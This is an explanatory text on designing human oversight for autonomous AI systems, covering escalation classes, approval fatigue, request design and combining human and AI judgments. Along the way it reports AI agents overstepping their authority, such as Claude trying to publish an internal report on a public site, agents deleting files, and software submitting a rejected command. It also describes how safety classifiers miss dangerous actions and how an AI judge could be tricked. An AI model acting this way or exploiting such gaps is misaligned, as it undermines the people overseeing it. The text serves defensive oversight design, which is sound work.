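Independent checks take longer than primed ones, so an organisation that wants them has to decide which actions need them. Escalation means sending a proposed action to a person instead of letting the system proceed. Every escalation uses some of the reviewers' attention, so escalating trivial actions leaves less for dangerous ones. Designers should therefore escalate the actions where a person is most likely to prevent harm.

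### Sorting actions into four classes

A designer can sort actions by whether the system proceeds, proceeds and reports, waits for one approval, or waits for several. The choice depends on four properties of the action. Severity is how much harm the action could do if it is wrong. Reversibility is whether someone could fully undo it before the harm occurs. Reach is how many people or systems it affects outside the task. Uncertainty covers both what the action will do and whether anyone asked for it.

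1. List the kinds of action the system can take, and describe each by its effect.
2. Rate the severity, reversibility and reach of each by its worst plausible result, not its usual one.
3. Require several approvals if the action could cause grave harm that nobody could undo.
4. Require one approval for any other action that is hard to undo, could do serious harm or affects people outside the task.
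5. Let the system proceed and report if someone could easily undo the action but would first need to know about it. Let it simply proceed if the action changes nothing of consequence.
6. Move a particular action up one class if the system is unsure what it will do or whether anyone authorised it.

The table applies these steps to a system that runs the pumps and valves of a town's water supply.

| Class | Example |
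|---|---|
| Proceed | Read a pressure sensor |
| Proceed and report | Change a pump's speed within set limits |
| One approval | Close a main, cutting off a street for an hour |
| Several approvals | Raise the chlorine dose above its normal range |

If two sensors disagree about the pressure, the change in pump speed moves up a class and waits for approval. Reporting is a safeguard only if somebody reads the report in time. If a wrong pump speed could drain a tank in six hours, staff who read the report the next morning will be too late to prevent the damage.

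*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly recommends letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. Organisations have to judge where to draw the lines, and should expect to move them as they learn which requests their reviewers reject.

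Designers often make the mistake of sorting actions by name instead of by effect. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of misuse of file access by AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. In 52 of the reports, a filter judged a command by its text instead of its effect. Blocking the usual delete command achieves little when many other commands also delete files.

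Sorting each action separately can also miss harm that several actions cause together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, yet sending the file breaks the instruction. Similarly, a rule that escalates any payment over £1,000 can miss ten payments of £900. Limits should therefore apply to running totals, and the software that sorts actions needs a record of where each file or sum of money came from.

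Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts actions by whether they need checking. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files within the user's project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version-control software. An AI classifier checks almost every other action before it runs. The classifier's rules block actions that destroy data irreversibly, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources or affect systems that other people share. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

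The classifier still let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to permanent deletion. Designers should therefore rate uncertainty about whether the user authorised an action separately from uncertainty about the action's effect.

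### What a higher threshold saves and lets through

Suppose the sorting sends 200 requests a day to reviewers, and each takes three minutes to review. That is 10 reviewer-hours a day, or 20 if two people must review every request. Requests tend to arrive in bursts. If half of them come within two hours, the organisation needs at least three people on duty during that time, or five if every request needs two reviewers.

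Now suppose the organisation reclassifies its 200 requests so that 150 can proceed with a report, 40 need one approval and 10 need two. The resulting 60 reviews take three hours at three minutes each. If it keeps the original ten hours of staff time, it can give each review ten minutes, enough for many reviewers to work out their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

The saving carries a risk, because some of the 150 actions may be dangerous. Many systems give each proposal a risk score and send those above a threshold to reviewers. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and its reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous actions they see.

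| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to reviewers | 200 | 80 |
| Reviewer-hours | 10 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions that reviewers never see | 1 | 2 |
| Dangerous actions that reviewers see but miss | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The higher threshold saves six hours of staff time a day but lets through 0.8 additional dangerous actions. That may be worthwhile if the extra action is a mistaken refund, but not if it is a poisoning.

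Anthropic's classifier shows the same trade-off with real data. It has a fast first stage, which errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage, which rechecks flagged actions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to the 17% mentioned above. The second stage prevents about 81 interruptions to users for every 1,000 ordinary actions.

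The table's figures also hold only if reviewers are as careful with 200 requests as with 80. If their catch rate fell to 60% under the heavier load, they would miss 3.6 dangerous actions and the system would let through 4.6 in total, more than with the higher threshold. The lower threshold is safer only if reviewers catch at least 71%.

### Approval fatigue and Anthropic's study

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on it with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester coded with Claude Code and answered its permission requests. Partway through the session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the research company that recruited the testers recorded whether they approved it.

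Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Perhaps those commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

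In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. This is limited evidence of fatigue, since most of those actions are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

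The experiment has several limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. If the people who reached 50 requests were also those who clicked fastest, part of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect differences between the testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default.

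Each tester also reviewed alone, so the study doesn't show how a pair would have done. If two testers had missed commands independently and either could block, they would have stopped about 25% of the commands. Adding a second reviewer would therefore have helped little if neither person was reading the requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

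Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems an organisation depends on). This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people handle a long stream of mostly routine requests. Someone who gets one request a week, about a change that could take down a hospital's records, may read it much more carefully, though the experiment did not test this.

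### How many requests are too many

If reviewers become less attentive as they review more actions, escalating more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An AI model scored the risk of the less clear-cut actions, and fixed rules scored the rest.

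The labels were also debatable. Turan had an AI model judge the actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers did.

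Turan then assigned a penalty to each type of error: 1 point for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. With these penalties and a reviewer who never tired, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

The result changed when Turan simulated a reviewer who tires. This reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests (the reviewer's capacity), then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests reaches that minimum at the 65th. The table shows the share of dangerous actions (all those not labelled safe) that got past both the software and the reviewer.

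| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation and do not directly measure how fast real reviewers tire. Turan acknowledges that full escalation does worse because the simulation assumes reviewers tire as requests accumulate. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, as a real one could by taking a break. An organisation should not copy the 64%, but it could measure its own reviewers' accuracy at different workloads and make the same calculation. Increasing capacity can also help as much as choosing the best threshold. With a capacity of 50, escalating everything let through less danger than the best policy did with a capacity of 25.

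However, fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions of about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another reviewed only the ten that an AI model had escalated, including all seven excessive ones. The group with fewer requests approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this result does not refute the case for a budget, but it suggests that reducing requests helps only when reviewers are short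 of attention.

A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their rules blocked few actions automatically, and overall the group stopped fewer excessive actions than people without rules. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. Still, an organisation that writes rules should decide which actions the system must never take, because "ask" is easy to choose but takes up reviewers' attention later.

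### Referral rules that adjust to workload

A fixed threshold sends reviewers the most requests on the busiest days, when they have the least time for each. An alternative is to take their workload into account when deciding what to refer. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out such a rule for a machine that classifies a batch of cases and can refer some to a person:

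benefit of referral = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the person decides at a given workload

For each possible workload, the machine picks the cases with the largest benefits and adds up those benefits. It then chooses the workload with the highest total.

Participants in the experiment classified objects on a simulated radar screen. The penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. If the machine estimates a 40% chance that an object is hostile, its expected loss is 4.8 points whichever way it decides (0.4 × 12 or 0.6 × 8). A participant who followed the instructions perfectly would identify 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless ones, for an expected loss of about 0.8 points. Referring the object to that person therefore saves about 4 points. If the machine estimates only a 5% chance, its expected loss is 0.6 points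 and the person's is about 0.4, so a referral saves very little.

Now suppose that overload reduces the person's detection rate to 75% and raises their false alarm rate to 20%. Compared with leaving each object to the machine, referring the uncertain one still lowers the expected loss by about 2.6 points, but referring the easy one raises it by about 1.1 points. As workload rises, the easy cases should be the first ones left to the machine.

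Kaza and colleagues estimated people's accuracy at several workloads from 18 participants. With another 14, they compared their rule for referring objects to people against picking seven at random from each batch of 30. Over 12 rounds, the rule referred 70 to 100 objects and random selection referred 84. For a similar amount of human work, the penalty for errors was significantly lower under the rule, though random selection is an easy standard to beat. The software also randomly labelled any object that participants did not reach within two minutes, so part of the decline in accuracy at high workloads came from running out of time.

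In their computer simulations, a fixed workload filled with the most beneficial cases did almost as well as one that varied from batch to batch. A fixed daily quota is also easier for organisations to staff. However, the participants could rest between rounds, so the experiment did not measure fatigue over a working day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that models how a person's performance declines with workload and adjusts referrals accordingly.

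A quota suits only actions that the machine could acceptably decide alone. It must never let an action that needs several approvals proceed with none because reviewers are busy. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Signs of overload include a lengthening queue, less time spent on each request, fewer rejections and a smaller share of planted errors caught. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people even when a machine could make them, so that reviewers keep the skill to judge the others.

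### What an approval request should show

Reviewers with plenty of time can still approve a dangerous action if they can't see from the request what the action will do. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31 involved uninformative approval requests. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of requests. Of the incidents with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. The reports can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur, because people chose to publish them.

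Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four request designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Sound actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
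| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last design stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, so reviewers did not have to work it out from the log. This seemed to help further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such violations with either design. A diagram of the steps might work better for these than a single statement.

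Better requests also take longer to read. At these speeds, 200 short descriptions would take 54 minutes to read, and 200 requests in the last design would take 111. Reviewers can spare that time more easily if their organisation has already stopped escalating trivial actions. Even with the best design, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Most real reviewers would see far fewer unsafe actions than the volunteers did, and may read less carefully as a result.

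The water system might ask "Close valve V-14?" and offer two buttons. A more useful request would look like this:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Repair the leak without interrupting the hospital's supply |
| Effect | Closes valve V-14. About 60 homes on Mill Street lose water for an hour. The hospital keeps its supply. |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, within five minutes, though the water may be cloudy for several hours |
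| What the system is unsure of | The pipe map is from 1998, so other homes may also lose water |
| Alternatives | Wait until 2 a.m., repair the pipe at low pressure, or leave the leak until tomorrow |
| Evidence | Pressure readings and pipe map |

An approval request should first state the action's effect, in words the reviewer can compare with the instruction. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting that instruction exactly, because people may misremember what they asked for. The facts should come from software that records what the agent does, not from the agent's account. Anthropic similarly withholds Claude's explanations from its classifier, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The request should not recommend approval, since a recommendation would prime the reviewer.

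Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer requests for approval. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. The word "reversible" is too vague on its own, because a reviewer needs to know how long the reversal takes, who can do it and what would remain changed afterwards.

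Designers can sometimes make an action reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area. At the end, the user sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. This method cannot help with actions that take effect immediately, such as revealing a password or opening a valve, so people still need to approve those beforehand.

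A request should also show when evidence is missing. Hossain and colleagues designed software that marks an action as allowed, in violation or unknown, and treats missing records as unknown instead of assuming that the action is safe. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing. Otherwise reviewers may examine a lot of evidence without noticing that none of it shows whether the action is safe. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents at work. They ran tests and looked through the results, but none of these checks could have revealed the hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. For a risky action, the request could therefore name the test that would reveal a mistake and show whether anyone has run it.

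Showing reviewers the alternatives to a proposed action gives them something to compare it with. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer who sees only the second step might take it for a routine upload. Also showing the options of retrying later or choosing another internal drive gives the reviewer an obvious reason to refuse.

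Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If a reviewer refuses to close valve V-14 because the street must keep its water, the system should not then propose closing valve V-15, which would cut off the same street. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because reviewers may be approving out of fatigue. A system that stops asking about actions people usually approve could end up permanently allowing actions that a tired reviewer approved out of habit.

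### Reviewing plans and actions

Many dangerous actions can be understood only as part of a sequence, which is a reason to review the whole plan before work begins. The reviewer can see the system's goal, question its assumptions and suggest another approach before anyone has spent time on the first one. Reviewing one plan can also replace dozens of separate requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions.

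That difference suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or want to add a detail, while a single action offers less to disagree with. Nobody planted dangerous steps in those plans, so the rate at which users catch such steps is unknown.

The main weakness of plan review is that the system may not do what the plan describes. A step may fail, the situation may change, or the plan may be vague enough to permit several different actions. "Isolate the leak" could mean closing one valve or shutting down a district. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a procedure for reducing this gap between plan and action. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for ambiguities that would affect the result and asks the user to resolve them. Before reporting back, it reviews any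 failures and significant departures from the plan. This helps, but an agent that has misunderstood the plan may not recognise that it has departed from it, so a separate record of its actions is still necessary.

Checks during the work can catch a departure from the plan before later steps build on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem and found that most current agents work from start to finish, leaving users to inspect the result. If the second of ten steps is wrong, the user may not discover the mistake until eight more steps have relied on it. Checking after every step would avoid this but bring back the stream of requests that plan review was meant to replace. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study's 48 participants preferred checks at intermediate points to a single check at the end.

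A reviewer's decision must also control what the system does next. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which a spacecraft operator rejects a command update but the software submits it anyway. In another, a military officer approves the cancellation of two strikes, but the agent cancels only one and asks for approval again while the other remains active. In both scenarios, the interface records the person's decision correctly. The paper therefore tests separately whether a system stops the actions people reject and whether it completes the ones they approve.

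A practical compromise is to have reviewers approve the plan once, with explicit limits, and require separate approval for the steps that are hardest to undo. For the leak on Mill Street, reviewers might approve closing V-14 for up to an hour and repairing the pipe. They would still have to approve any unusual chlorine dose just before the system applied it, when they could see the latest water tests. The software should tie each approval to the exact valve, dose and time the reviewers saw, and request approval again if any of them changes. If V-14 jams and the system proposes closing a valve that supplies the hospital, it needs a new approval.

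## Combining separate judgments from people and an AI

Reviewers can reach their own judgment if they see a proposed action's effects and the evidence for them, but no recommendation. An AI can assess the same action separately. The organisation then has at least two answers and needs a rule to combine them into one decision. That rule affects how many people the organisation needs and how much harm an AI error can cause.

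### Five rules and what they need

The table compares five rules for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a proposed action is safe.

| Rule | How it works | Data needed to run it | Human judgments per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | A person sees the AI's answer, then decides | None | 1 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | A person and an AI judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree | None | 1, plus 1 for each disagreement |
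| Majority vote of three people | The answer with more votes wins | None | 2, plus 1 for each disagreement |
| Weighted vote | More accurate judges count for more | Each judge's record on cases with known answers | Usually 2 or more |
| Deferral | Software gives each case to whichever judge is likelier to be right | Many past cases with known answers, and people's judgments on them | Less than 1 |

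An organisation can start using any of the first three rules immediately. It still needs some cases with known answers to check whether the rule works, because all three can do harm if the judges are little better than chance.

### How the hybrid confirmation tree works

The tree has four steps:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without receiving the person's answer.
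3. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer becomes the decision.

At least one person therefore supports every decision, and nobody has to judge whether to trust the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the tree's accuracy. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, it is:

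p·a + p(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

The terms cover the three ways to reach the right answer. Either the first person and the AI are both right, or only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. In 1,000 cases, the first person and the AI are both right in 680 and both wrong in 30. They disagree in the other 290, and the tie-breaker settles 232 of those correctly. The tree is therefore right in 912 cases, or 91.2%. The 30 cases in which both are wrong never reach the tie-breaker.

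A majority vote of three such people would be right 89.6% of the time. Even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed, the vote would need 2.32 human judgments per case on average, compared with 1.29 for the tree. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared these two rules on six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

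The tree is less accurate than the majority vote if the AI is less accurate than the people and all errors are independent. Correlated errors can change this, because people tend to share more mistakes with each other than with an AI. Adding a slightly less accurate AI may therefore help more than adding a third person. If people and the AI nearly always make mistakes on the same cases, the tree cannot outperform both the majority vote and the AI alone.

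The AI may also be accurate enough to do better without the tree, which overrules it only when two people both disagree with it. If errors are independent, two people who are each right 80% of the time are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. The tree then improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). Above that, the people overrule more right answers than wrong ones. An organisation may still want human approval for legal or ethical reasons, even though it is unlikely to increase accuracy.

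For an autonomous system, the AI judge must be separate from the system that proposed the action, because the proposer already favours going ahead. If the organisation counts the proposal as the AI's judgment, one person's approval is enough for the action to proceed, while blocking it takes two people. This is less safe than having one person check alone, as the earlier figures for two checkers show. The same thing happens if an attacker tricks a separate AI judge into approving everything.

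### AI advice as a signal detection problem

With AI advice, the outcome depends on what people do when they disagree with the AI. Berger and colleagues treat this as a problem in signal detection, a theory that psychologists use to describe how well people distinguish a signal from noise. The signal is correct advice. The hit rate is how often people accept correct advice that contradicts their own answer, and the false alarm rate is how often they accept wrong advice that does so. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the accuracy of AI advice is:

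p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − p)·a·(hit rate)

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues studied, people who disagreed with correct advice accepted it 34% of the time. When they disagreed with wrong advice, they rejected it 80% of the time, for a false alarm rate of 20%. With the same person and AI as before, the formula gives 0.68 + 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.34, or 83.4%. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

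Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a result. People may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they may be too reluctant to accept any advice. The measures are:

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. Discrimination is 0 if people accept good and bad advice equally often. A positive bias means they tend to reject advice, and a negative bias means they tend to accept it. Rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad and rejected most of both.

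To match the tree's 91.2% without any bias, they would need to accept 80% of correct advice and only 20% of wrong advice, a discrimination of about 1.68. They would have to judge the AI's answer as well as someone new to the case judges the case itself, which is difficult when they have just reached the opposite conclusion.

### What the ten datasets showed

Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people to compare the tree with AI advice. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Each dataset contained judgments made with AI advice and without it. The researchers took the unaided judgments, formed every possible pair of a first person and a tie-breaker, and calculated what the tree would have decided.

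The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% credible interval 3.73 to 5.27). The tree needed a second person in 20% of cases for expert colonoscopists and in 49% for people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. At those rates, a team handling 1,000 cases a day would need 200 to 490 extra judgments a day.

The tree's performance depends greatly on the tie-breaker. Berger and colleagues took five datasets in which the same people had judged cases with and without advice, and sorted those people into low, middle and high performers. When a middle performer went first, the tree did 9.7 points better than AI advice if the tie-breaker was a high performer, but 3.3 points worse if the tie-breaker was a low performer. Since most cases never reach the tie-breaker, an organisation can reserve its best people for that role.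 Many organisations instead have senior staff sign off everything in their approval queues, which leaves them little time for the difficult cases.

Four of the datasets also included versions with explanations of the AI's answer, such as highlighting of the words that had influenced it. The tree did better than these versions in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. However, in three of the 11 wins, people saw the AI's explanation but not its answer, so they were not receiving advice in the usual sense. In another four, the estimated probability that the tree was better by more than one percentage point was only 51% to 55%.

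All three losses involved the fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time on these, but people working alone were right only about 51% of the time, which made them poor tie-breakers. People who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy did about 6 points better than the tree, presumably because they learned to defer to the AI.

These results all come from recombining existing answers, and nobody ran the tree as a live procedure. In live use, tie-breakers would know they had been called in because of a disagreement, and might guess which answer came from the AI. The people who judged first might also try less hard because they knew an AI was judging the same case. The group that ran both studies also developed the tree, so a live trial by other researchers would be especially valuable.

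### What happens when the AI is wrong

The 91.2% figure assumes that tie-breakers are as accurate on disputed cases as on others. In the datasets, tie-breakers chose the right answer in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but in only 47% when it was wrong, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. At these rates, the tree's accuracy in the example falls to 0.68 + 0.12 × 0.47 + 0.17 × 0.71, or about 85.7%. That is still higher than the 83.4% for AI advice, but less than one point higher than the accuracy of the AI alone.

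The same rates show that most of the tree's advantage came from tie-breakers siding with the AI more often than people receiving advice did. This helped because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a discrimination of about 0.48 and a bias of about −0.31. Their discrimination was hardly better than the 0.43 of people receiving advice. These are averages across very different tasks, so they may not hold for any one of them. But they suggest that an organisation with a reliable AI could get part of the benefit by showing its reviewers how accurate the AI has been.

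The tree sided with the AI more often than people with AI advice did, so it was right about 12 percentage points less often when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more often when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The table applies the observed rates to 1,000 cases in the example.

| | AI advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when the AI was right | 112 | 49 |
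| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong | 54 | 94 |
| All wrong decisions | 166 | 143 |

If all errors count equally, the tree is better. If errors made when the AI was wrong count twice as much as other errors, the weighted error total is about 220 for AI advice and 237 for the tree, so AI advice is better. In this example, AI advice is better once those errors count more than about 1.6 times as much as the others. With the pooled results from the ten datasets, the threshold is about 2.9.

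Such a difference in harm is quite plausible for autonomous systems. If a company tunes its AI judge to avoid interrupting work, most of the AI's mistakes will be dangerous actions that it passes as safe. Many of the errors people make when the AI is right may be false stops, which usually do much less harm. A designer should therefore find out what kind of mistakes the AI makes before choosing the tree for its overall accuracy.

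The designer can also change which kinds of mistakes the AI makes. Berger and colleagues point out, in their paper comparing the tree with majority voting, that an AI's balance between misses and false alarms is easier to adjust than a person's. Suppose each person catches 80% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 5% of sound ones. A balanced AI catches 85% and wrongly blocks 5%, while a strict one catches 95% and wrongly blocks 15%. If all errors are independent, the results are as follows.

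| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with the balanced AI | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Tree with the strict AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| One person and the balanced AI, either can block | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| One person and the strict AI, either can block | 1.0% | 19.3% |

The strict AI makes the tree safer and only modestly increases false stops, but it nearly doubles the share of sound actions that need a tie-breaker, from 9.5% to 18.5%. Even with an AI that caught every dangerous action, the tree would miss 4% of them, because two mistaken people can outvote the AI. For an action that could poison a town's water, letting either the person or the AI block it makes more sense. The tree suits decisions where wrongly stopping an action does about as much harm as wrongly allowing it.

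### Weighted votes and mixed diagnostic groups

A weighted vote uses what an organisation knows about each judge's accuracy. If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A person who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and an AI that is right 85% of the time gets 1.73. Two such people have a combined weight of 2.77, which is enough to outvote this AI but not one that is right 95% of the time, whose weight would be 2.94.

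In a weighted vote between one person and one AI, fixed weights are useless because the judge with the larger weight decides every case. The vote therefore needs more judges, or weights that change with each judge's confidence in the particular case. It also needs enough past cases to estimate the weights, and new estimates whenever the AI or the staff change. Dangerous failures may be too rare to provide enough cases.

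Weighted votes are more useful when there are many possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined diagnoses from doctors and five large language models on 2,133 written medical cases. The doctors supplied 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses through an online platform. Software matched each diagnosis to a standard medical code, so different names for the same disease counted together. Each diagnosis then received the weight of the doctor or model that gave it, divided by its rank on that doctor's or model's list.

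Suppose two doctors each have a weight of 1 and an AI has a weight of 1.2. One doctor ranks pneumonia first, the other ranks asthma first and the AI ranks bronchitis first, but all three rank histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, second. Histoplasmosis leads the combined ranking with a score of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6, even though none of them ranked it first. Bronchitis scores 1.2, and pneumonia and asthma score 1 each.

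Zöller and colleagues found that mixed groups of doctors and AIs were more accurate than doctors alone or AIs alone. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models outperformed the average doctor. This is probably because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it in 30% to 38% of cases. The models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong, so the judgments of a panel of several AIs may be less independent than they appear.

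The models in this study, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. More accurate models leave fewer mistakes for doctors to correct, so the benefit of adding a doctor may have shrunk. The doctors worked from written vignettes, which editors had chosen partly for their teaching value, and could not examine patients. As in the studies of the tree, the researchers combined the answers afterwards, so they did not test whether a doctor treating a patient would follow the group's diagnosis.

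### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training software to predict, for each case, whether a person or the AI is more likely to be right. The software needs example cases that both have judged and that have a known right answer. It then looks for patterns, such as the AI doing badly on blurred images.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on 60% of cases and 70% of the time on the rest, for an average of 85%. People are right 80% of the time on both kinds. If the software could sort the cases perfectly, it would keep the easier ones and send the rest to a person. The combined accuracy would be 89%, close to the tree's 91.2%, with only 0.4 human judgments per case instead of 1.29.

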